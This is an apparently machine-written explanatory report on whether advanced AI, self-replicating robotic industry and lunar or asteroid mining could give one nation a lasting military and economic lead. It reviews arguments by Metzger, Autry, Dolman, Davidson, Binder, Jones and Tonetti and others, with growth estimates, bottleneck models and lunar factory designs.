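# Would advanced AI and space mining give leading nations decisive military and economic dominance?

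## What is claimed and who claims it

Space mining means taking water, metals and other materials from the Moon and asteroids. So far governments have brought back only samples. Some engineers, economists and military writers argue that a nation that combined space mining with advanced AI would gain a lead over every other nation, and some of them think the others would never catch up.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), four scientists and engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, state the claim most plainly. Their paper, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, first published in an engineering journal in 2013, models how a small shipment of robots and machines on the Moon might build a larger set, which would then build a larger one again. Most of the paper covers masses, power supplies and production rates, but one paragraph near the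 end discusses nations. It argues that land, energy, ores and the size and schooling of the workforce limit what a country can make on Earth, while a robotic industry spread across the solar system would have a billion times the resources, would build its own workers, and could copy a skill from one robot to all the others. The nation that first started and controlled such an industry would therefore hold "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any nation that came second, which Metzger and colleagues call a significant national security risk. They inferred this lead from the growth rate and did not test it, since their model includes no second nation.

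### What the argument needs

Getting from a robot on the Moon to a nation that nobody can resist takes five steps.

1. Machines replace labour. Robots and software have to do the digging, refining, assembly and repair with few or no people on site.
2. Industry multiplies itself. The factories have to make the parts for more factories. Engineers call the share of its own parts that an industry can make its closure, and at full closure it imports nothing.
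3. The leader's economy outgrows the others. It has to start earlier or grow faster, and rivals must not catch up through technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, hiring, publication or theft.
4. Space resources make the lead permanent. The leader has to reach them first and then keep enough of them from latecomers.
5. Wealth becomes military superiority. The leader has to turn output into forces that rivals can neither match nor deter, and has to do it before they react.

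Hardly anyone who makes the claim defends all five.

The first step involves AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson for a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, extends the term to include physical labour done through robots. Metzger and colleagues require much less capable AI at first. On their scale of robot intelligence, which runs from insect through lizard, mouse and monkey to human, their lunar industry needs only the mouse level, meaning machines that improve at a task through simple positive and negative feedback. The higher levels matter later, when the industry moves out to the asteroids and signal delays make it impractical to steer from Earth.

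The later steps depend on how exponential growth works. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every period, so the time it takes to double stays constant. Suppose nation A lands 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon and the stock triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. Metzger and colleagues use this rate for the energy consumption of a mature space industry. Nation B lands 100 tonnes of the same machinery two years later, when A has 900. After five more years, B has 24,300 tonnes and A has 218,700. A still has nine times as much as B, but the gap has grown from 800 tonnes to 194,400.

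On this arithmetic, a "perpetual lead" is a fixed ratio whose size depends on the head start and the doubling time. By Davidson's rough figure, national economies have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. At that pace, a two-year head start gives a lead of less than 5 per cent. The ratio lasts only while both sides grow at the same rate. Metzger and colleagues expect exponential growth to continue until the limits of the whole solar system begin to constrain the industry. When the leader reaches those limits, the follower catches up, unless the leader already occupies what the follower needs. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends largely on whether anyone can hold resources in space against others. Davidson's own argument relies on a stronger assumption, superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the larger economy's proportional lead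 also grows.

### Three meanings of dominance

In this literature, "dominance" can mean at least three things. The first is a larger economy, which the United States has now, with about a quarter of world output, though it cannot dictate policy to China. The second is the power to coerce, as when a country that controls a vital mineral threatens to stop selling it. The third is control of everyone else.

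The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the last of these its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage", in 2014. He defined an actor as having this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Under this definition, a country could have such an advantage and never use it. Bostrom was writing about superintelligent machines and whoever controlled them, while Davidson applies the term to countries that grow rich.

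### The near-term version

One form of the claim covers the next decade or two and requires neither AGI nor factories that build factories. It concerns ice at the lunar poles, which solar or nuclear power could split into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel; minerals for which the United States now depends on China; and position in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon and around the Moon.

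Autry (2023), a professor of space policy and business at Arizona State University, made this case to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in December 2023. His testimony, *The Mineral Supply Chain and the New Space Race*, draws on the history of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, wind turbines and electric cars. A couple of decades earlier, he said, a single Californian mine had supplied most of the world. Chinese producers sold below the market price until the mine shut, then raised prices steeply once they had a monopoly, which let Beijing threaten an embargo whenever it wanted to move US policy. Autry expects China to treat the Moon and asteroids in the same way and to use its dominance as a supplier to coerce "political and military concessions from nations large and small".

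Autry gave no date and no quantities. To repeat the rare-earth story from space, China would have to deliver metal more cheaply than mines on Earth for long enough to close them. Otherwise, it would only add another seller to the market. The most striking deposit he cited is a mass anomaly of at least 2.18 × 10¹⁸ kilograms beneath the Aitken Basin at the Moon's south, which may be the metal core of something that struck the Moon. It probably extends more than 300 kilometres down, and the deepest mines on Earth reach about four, so it does not help his argument much. He also told the subcommittee that a couple of prominent space mining companies had already failed without bringing any material back to Earth or earning any return for their shareholders.

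Arneri (2024), in *The Future Is Stellar*, a student paper at the Harvard Kennedy School, also worries about supply. China processes nearly 90 per cent of rare earths and nearly all natural graphite, and it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, apparently in response to American controls on chips. But Arneri sees infrastructure as the source of lasting advantage. If the United States built refuelling stations in space, later arrivals would come to depend on them, giving it "a dominant position". The first firms could also build supply chains at a scale newcomers could not match, patent their equipment and lobby for rules that suited them.

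Arneri acknowledges the obstacles. A mining mission might cost $2.6 billion before any processing. Three missions to collect asteroid samples cost between $300 million and $1.16 billion each and retrieved only grams. Bringing back large amounts of metal would also lower the price that was supposed to pay for the mining, so Arneri suggests restricting the supply. She prefers asteroids to the Moon because they are so far apart that two states would seldom want the same one. That is a fair reason to expect less conflict, but also a reason to doubt that one country could shut the others out, since astronomers have identified more than 1.4 million asteroids and no single refuelling station is on the way to all of them.

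Similar arguments are made at the schools where American officers study. Bartlow, a lieutenant colonel at the Air War College, urged the United States to develop capabilities in cislunar space for its resources and strategic advantage. A paper from the National Defense University (2025) proposed a US Department of Space, a bank that would draw allied money into cislunar infrastructure, and a law to encourage lunar extraction. Garretson, who used to direct a space task force at Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, describes a "Bluewater School" of thinkers who see fighting in space as only one part of making the country a spacepower. The starkest warning is in a report quoted by the news site Inside Outer Space. It urges the US Space Force to move into cislunar space now, because a latecomer might find that "even a massive investment cannot fully breach the lead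 established by adversaries". That lead consists of freedom of movement and precedents that others cannot undo, which is very different from Metzger's billion-fold industry, although the language is nearly the same.

Air University has also endorsed an idea closer to Metzger's. Its short notice *Exponential industrialization of space* (2017) calls such industrialisation more important than combat lasers and hypersonic fighters, and attributes the same view to the faculty of the university's Space Horizons programme.

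Other specialists reject the near-term case. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), a non-profit research centre that advises the US government on space, described a dispute between two specialists. Namrata Goswami foresees a robust economy in cislunar space, the region between Earth and the Moon, that the Space Force will need to protect. Bleddyn Bowen of Leicester University sees little economic or military advantage there. He argues that the Space Force exists to support conventional and nuclear operations on Earth, and that activity around the Moon does not contribute to them.

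Official American policy has adopted many of the goals but little of the argument that whoever arrives first wins for good. President Trump signed an executive order on space on 18 December 2025. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025), the order calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, for the first elements of a permanent outpost and a lunar reactor ready for launch. The text that Via Satellite (2025) quotes describes superiority in space as "a measure of national vision and willpower" and credits the technologies behind it with contributing to the nation's strength, security and prosperity. Neither claim implies that an early lead would be permanent.

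The Chinese statement that Autry cites comes from Ouyang Ziyuan, chief scientist of China's lunar exploration programme, who said that three space shuttle flights a year could bring back enough fuel for everyone on Earth. He meant helium-3, an isotope that is scarce on Earth, seems to be more plentiful in lunar soil, and might suit fusion reactors. Autry grants that American specialists still argue over whether it is practical. The remark is about energy and does not concern a lead over other countries. *Ten Years Later* (2025), from the American Foreign Policy Council, gives a more ambitious figure of $10 trillion for a Moon–Earth economic zone. The report is an American think tank's account of Chinese plans, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing expects to gain.

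### Dolman's "Astropolitik"

Everett Dolman, a professor at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, made the most sweeping claim that doesn't involve AI. His *Astropolitik* (2002) adapts the work of Halford Mackinder, a British geographer who explained world history through the control of key regions. Dolman assumes that space resources are so vast that a state with effective control of them could dictate the political, military and economic fate of every government on Earth. Spacecraft reach those resources through low Earth orbit, a narrow band. Getting there is the hard part of any journey, because going on to lunar orbit takes less than half the effort of the climb from the ground. Dolman therefore treats low Earth orbit as a chokepoint, like a strait in naval strategy.

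Havercroft and Duvall, in *Critical astropolitics*, quote the dictum that follows from this, that whoever holds low Earth orbit holds the space around Earth, whoever holds that space dominates the planet, and whoever dominates the planet "determines the destiny of humankind". They also describe Dolman's plan, in which the United States would leave the existing legal regime for space and let states claim territory there for commerce. It would then seize low Earth orbit, using lasers or other weapons in orbit to stop rival states from deploying anything there, while letting them pass through to trade. A national agency would coordinate the commercial, civilian and military projects.

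In this argument, a state takes orbit by force first and gains wealth afterwards, which reverses the usual order. The dominance it describes is control of everyone. Dolman thought the United States was the country most likely to run a "benign hegemony" because its government answers to its people. Havercroft and Duvall reply that it answers to 300 million people, which would leave about 95 per cent of humanity with no say over the power that ruled them, and they call the result an empire. Dolman's own position is hard to establish. He chose the word *Astropolitik* for its unpleasant resemblance to the German *Geopolitik*, which the Nazis used to justify conquest, and wrote that the outcome it refers to is neither inevitable nor desirable.

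His central premise has support even from Daniel Deudney, a political theorist who favours cooperation between states. Deudney wrote in 1983 that a single country with effective control of space could rule the planet. He concluded that the great powers should bind themselves together in joint projects so that no country ever gained that control. Both men describe what would follow from control. It is a separate and harder question whether rivals with nuclear missiles would let a country establish it.

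In his paper *New Frontiers, Old Realities*, Dolman (2012) applied the thesis to China and forecast a war for control of outer space. He wrote that the war might already have begun and that most people would not notice it, which makes the forecast hard to check. Burris (2013), a US Air Force major, replied in the same journal, calling the proposal to seize low orbit a "disquieting nostrum".

### The long-term version

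Autry's case depends heavily on lunar mining making a profit, but Metzger and colleagues' does not. The industry they describe can grow without selling anything to Earth because it builds itself from the material it mines. They expect the lunar stage to take about 20 years. Their calculation then starts from an industry that uses 10¹⁵ joules of energy a year, compared with 10²⁰ for the United States. If its energy use tripled every year, it would pass the United States within 11 years and use a million times as much energy after 12 more. They predict industrial capacity but do not explain how its owner would use it against anyone, or why a rival would wait three or four decades while it grew.

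Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He thinks it probably could, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Resources in space could then make the lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. His timeline starts when AGI arrives, and he doesn't say when that will be. Output would have to double every couple of years at some point, and he finds it plausible that it could double in weeks at the limits of technology. He also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

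Unusually, the leader on this route need not attack anyone or break any international norm. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, by trading, building and claiming what nobody owns. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission, because a country reduced to 1 per cent of world output might still have its missiles.

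In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into "permanent material superiority" by seizing unowned resources in the solar system, again without military action. Unlike Autry and Arneri, who want the United States to hurry, he wants everyone to slow down. He suggests agreements to restrict claims on space resources, perhaps taking effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. He thinks such proposals get little serious discussion because the people who would have to negotiate them consider very rapid expansion into space vanishingly unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years.

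## How automated industry could multiply itself

The long-term version of the claim depends on industry that can expand itself. Output pays for robots, and the robots' work raises output, which pays for more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses "industrial explosion" to mean the very fast growth that could follow once robots and automated factories build more of themselves.

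### Why people are the limit today

Companies already use machines to make machines, but national output still takes decades to double because most machines need people. In a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh lathe adds almost nothing because nobody is free to run it, and trained workers can't be manufactured like lathes. While the workforce stays the same size, each extra machine adds less than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. Eventually, investment does little more than replace what wears out. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume roughly four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment.

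If robots can do all the work, adding capital also adds labour, so returns to capital stop diminishing. Output is then proportional to capital, Y = aK, where a is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows at the rate sa − d, however large it is. If a is 0.5, s is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the stock grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in a little over two and a half years.

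Growth speeds up if *a* also rises as the economy gets larger. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves this for a model in which growing stocks of data and capital automate more and more tasks. Output in that model becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy can do that, so some limit outside the model has to slow growth before then.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly than rapid progress in AI. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots. They call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

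In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People would still lift, weld and wire, but they would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time, redesign processes and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold, based on three guesses multiplied together. They assume workers would become twice as productive, since the best in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and firms three times as productive, since the top firms outproduce the average by that much. They also assume that office workers who lose their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. The gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate also looks high, because the best firms probably owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice to workers would not supply, and ten times the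 output would need far more steel and electricity.

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. An array of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could take about a year with today's hardware and plenty of AI to control it.

One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but its authors think that running factories day and night would outweigh it. They add that better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

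The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. That estimate is too short, because the price assumes that the maker spreads the cost of its factories over many years. If the robot population doubled every year, new factories would have to repay their cost in one year instead of perhaps ten, and rushed construction would also cost more. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year. The authors trust this route less than the other one.

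Both estimates depend heavily on the corrections. The uncorrected manufacturing figure is two years, and the allowance for AI management is a guess. The appendix that derives the numbers gives "a few years", but the main text gives about one. For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

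Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, because makers learn to cut costs as they produce more. Figures from other industries suggest that the cost of robots would halve after their number had doubled between one and five times. Once robots cost half as much, the same output buys twice as many and the growth rate doubles. If costs halve after every three doublings and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on) stays below six years however many doublings it includes. Only a physical limit would end this superexponential growth.

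The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would assemble objects at the scale of atoms. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill, calls it "atomically precise manufacturing". Small things are quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can absorb material faster. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest doubling time could be days or weeks, based on animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, which can double in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in under ten minutes. These examples show that matter can copy itself quickly, but not that something copying itself at that speed could also build a power station. Fruit flies also live on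 food that other organisms have already made.

Davidson and Hadshar consider energy the most serious limit. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each ran on 100 watts like a human body, the planet could support 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built so far, or thirty doublings. When they extend the cost trends across all thirty, the final doubling takes anywhere from a few days to less than a second. Such a wide range is a good reason not to extend the trends that far. They also warn that if one kind of equipment got cheaper more slowly than robots did, it could hold back everything else.

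### A growth rate from industrial accounts

Binder made a more detailed calculation from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. He sets it out in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. For each of about 400 industries, the tables and companion data show the materials that a dollar of output uses up, the equipment and buildings it requires, and how fast these wear out. With no consumers to supply, every industry has to satisfy one equation:

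output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital required

The Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it, is the highest growth rate g that all the industries can sustain together. In an economy growing at that rate, machinery would rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. The table gives the rate for factories running around the clock, as in wartime, with each row adding another cost to those above it.

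| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start at that pace. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition industry by industry and measures size by energy output, since everything needs energy. If half of output is saved and construction adds a six-month delay, energy output in the model takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again.

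Binder's result of about a year agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both compare what American capital produces with what it costs and assume that machines can do every job in the chain. Binder acknowledges this assumption, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

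### One factory, with and without a bottleneck

A $1 billion factory complex that could build another $1 billion of factories in its first year would double its output annually if nothing wore out and every input could expand. After ten years, its output would be 1,024 times as large.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the inputs, by cost, are things that robots can't supply and nobody can get more of, such as the work of licensed inspectors or power from a grid at capacity. If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of them, the complex can build a second factory but can't run it, and output stays at $1 billion. Usually the amount needed can be reduced somewhat, for example by having inspectors check a sample instead of every part. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, no replacement is possible, and when it is one or more,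 enough of the plentiful inputs can make up for any shortage.

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs, σ, is below one, output has a ceiling. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that if inputs making up a share s of costs became infinitely abundant, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If s is 90 per cent, the ceiling is 10 times the original output when σ is 0.5, and 2.7 times when σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. The table shows how the complex grows as it reinvests everything it makes.

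| Year | Output if all inputs expand ($ billion) | 10% fixed, σ = 0.5 | 10% fixed, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

In the first year the bottleneck hardly shows. By the tenth it has cost more than 99 per cent of the output.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom robots had freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. If people still had to do one task in ten, production could grow tenfold, which takes a little over three years at one doubling a year. Much of the difference from Jones and Tonetti's result arises because their formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged. Binder's reply works for inspectors if other workers can retrain, but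 not for the grid. Moving workers also only delays the halt. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but that is a forecast and not part of the calculation.

### The economists' case for slow growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call such tasks "weak links" and base their forecast on them. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. Infinitely productive automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 per cent with σ at 0.3 and more than triple it with σ at 0.75.

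Jones and Tonetti also estimate from historical data that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and had only improved the machines they already used, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. But the data are shaky, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

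They project that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this extreme case takes decades, because growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his argument and bases its timescale on that delay.

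Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected even less. Jones and Tonetti cite his 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by under 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that put it at 0.7. Binder objects that such low forecasts in effect assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

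Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides hardly disagree about what would happen without them. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a different growth model, also finds that growth could become ten times faster only with full automation, though fully automating either production or research would be enough.

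The two forecasts also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, and the tasks they think people will keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Binder forecasts physical output, and his economy of steel, machinery and power plants doesn't need the first three. So GDP could grow slowly while the output of machinery doubled every year or two. Physical output matters more in a contest between nations, because an army needs drones and shells regardless of the price of childcare. The weak-link argument still applies within heavy industry, though, because factories need wiring and a shortage of electricians would delay them.

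### Building time, energy and land

Even with perfect robots, people would have to build the first factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months from a tiny base. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that lower a motor's speed to increase its force at each joint. If robot makers used the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

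Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them soars at the end of 2027. Three years later, they think, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The upper figure would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and some 40,000 construction workers, which a rich country could easily supply. Wartime precedents are mixed. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, but synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing. The estimates leave out robots that build robots, so they apply to the years before robots contribute much to their own production and are little guide to how fast production could eventually grow.

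Energy would slow the loop for longer. Binder's series finds that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. His estimated doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18 if solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels, or to about 17 if nuclear power does. The solar figure is too optimistic because it assumes four hours of storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Another reader suspected that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder thinks chips are too small a part of the total to matter much, but he had not studied them separately.

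His calculation leaves out land and permits because the tables record only things that industries make. He argues that competition would overcome regulation, since factories would move to the next American state if one banned the robots, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. This is a good argument that an explosion would happen somewhere, but a much weaker one that it would happen in any particular country. A country with the best AI could still lose years to planning disputes. The lunar industry described by Metzger and colleagues would have no neighbours to object, but it also could not order missing parts from a nearby supplier.

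### Signs of acceleration so far

Economic statistics might give early signs of an explosion in growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus devised six tests for such signs in the United States. He reasoned that growth could accelerate without limit only if computers and software could readily replace other inputs, meaning an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. In his simulation, with σ at 1.25 and the productivity of capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth still took about 70 years to become explosive.

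Four of the tests were negative or ambiguous. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) were too close to one to be conclusive. Productivity growth was not rising, and had averaged 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. The stock of capital was not growing faster than output. Nordhaus also could not find hidden productivity gains in the industries that buy information technology. Two tests were weakly positive, since capital's share of national income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. When he extended the trends, growth did not reach 20 per cent a year for about a century or more.

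Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before modern AI, but more recent figures give a similar result on the income test. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of American business income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth becomes explosive only when capital's share exceeds 80 per cent.

American output per hour is still growing at an ordinary pace, and AI's most visible effect on GDP so far is company spending on data centres. That spending raises output during construction, whether or not the finished AI makes anyone more productive.

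Robots have made clearer progress. Carmakers have begun testing humanoid robots in their factories. Binder reports that large language models can now control robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and systems trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This lends some support to his view that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. But a factory without people would need far more reliable robots than a demonstration does. A robot that completed each step of a ten-step job 95 per cent of the time would finish the whole job only about 60 per cent of the time.

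These signs rule out an industrial explosion already under way, but they are little evidence against a later one. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never does. Binder's projection also starts with almost no robots. A better early sign would be a steady fall in the hours of human work needed to build a robot or a factory, because industry can multiply without human workers only as those hours approach zero. Most humanoid robots are still far from reducing them. Denain and Rivière found that buyers mainly wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work.

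## How industry could be built from lunar and asteroid material

Any gear or chip that a lunar factory can't make has to arrive by rocket, whereas a factory on Earth can buy it from a supplier. Designers of a lunar industry therefore have to decide early which parts the machines will make and how to supply the rest.

### NASA's 100-tonne factory

In the summer of 1980, a ten-week NASA-sponsored study at the University of Santa Clara examined how far machines could run space missions without people. One team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon, described in the proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). The factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed", using only what was available on site. The seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots to assemble and repair machines.

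John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the growth rate that Binder calculated, had already described how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a robot surrounded by spare parts. It picks out each part listed on its instruction tape, joins the parts into a second robot, and copies the tape into it. Von Neumann assumed the parts were already made, but a lunar factory would have to make them from soil, which is the harder task.

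The team therefore spent much of its effort on closure, which it divided into closure in matter, energy and information. A factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from operators on Earth would still lack closure in information.

It is difficult to get a real factory to make all its own parts, because each machine added to fill a gap has parts that may need further machines. If making each part requires, on average, half a part that is not yet on the list of parts to be made, then 1,000 parts lead to 500 more, those lead to 250, and the list settles at 2,000. If each part requires one new part or more, the list never ends. The world's industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but the team did not know how small a set of machines could do the same.

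The other difficulty is that lunar soil consists mostly of six elements: oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium and magnesium. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million, so a kilogram of it would take some 70 tonnes of soil. The team calculated that a factory using the 84 elements that American industry consumes would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, while a factory designed around 18 elements would need 45. In every case the team examined, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product were enough for 90 per cent closure, and nearly all the additional soil was needed for the last 10 per cent.

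Freitas and Gilbreath's volume therefore suggests importing the last 5 to 10 per cent. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts": light, hard-to-make items such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The volume cites earlier studies that put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, but those studies were of factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts closure for the 1980 design at only 80 per cent, which would mean shipping 20 tonnes from Earth for every new 100-tonne factory.

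### A smaller and cruder start

Metzger and colleagues thought 100 tonnes was too much to land at the outset. They proposed sending a much smaller set of machines, too limited to copy itself, and improving the equipment with each generation. The first machines would come from Earth and be very good. Those machines would build a second, worse set on the Moon, which Metzger and colleagues compare to the machinery of the 1700s. They expect later generations to advance through the technology of the 1800s and 1900s much faster than people did, because engineers on Earth already know how to build it.

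The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It works like this:

1. Five small excavators, each weighing less than 90 kilograms, dig up about 20 kilograms of soil an hour.
2. One chemical plant produces gases and liquids such as oxygen, hydrogen and water. A second makes plastics and rubber from carbon and nitrogen in the polar ice, since lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of each.
3. A refinery extracts metals and ceramics.
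4. Eight 3D printers, four for small parts and four for large ones, turn these materials into about 4 kilograms of parts an hour.
5. Another machine makes solar cells, so that the next generation has power.
6. Three humanoid robots put everything together.

A two-tonne power station supplies the 64 kilowatts all this needs. If the Sun shines on the site 70 per cent of the time, the printers produce about 24 tonnes of parts a year, roughly three times the mass of the whole set. But the refinery's first alloys are weak, so the next machines must be two and a half times as heavy to do the same job.

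People on Earth would operate the robots at first. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so turning a screw by direct remote control would be very frustrating. Operators would instead work in a virtual copy of the site, and the robots would imitate the operators' actions.

| Generation | Mass compared with Earth-made machines | Electronics | Control of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
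| 1.0 | Same | Arrive inside finished machines | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2.0 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | Mostly from Earth, with a few crude parts made on the Moon | Operators on Earth |
| 3.0 | 1.5 times | 90% lunar, with chips from Earth | Operators, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | Same | 95% lunar | Close supervision |
| 5.0 | Same | 99% lunar, including chips | Loose supervision |
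| 6.0 | Same | All lunar | Almost none |

Metzger and colleagues assume that each generation of equipment works for two years, after which most of it is retired, but the solar cells and robots stay in use. Some of the output goes to other jobs. The third generation makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build the dust-free laboratories that chip-making needs. Material from the fifth is set aside for six spacecraft that will carry 72 tonnes of machinery to the asteroid belt. They would burn about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, less than 3 per cent of the liquids and gases that the lunar plants would have made by then.

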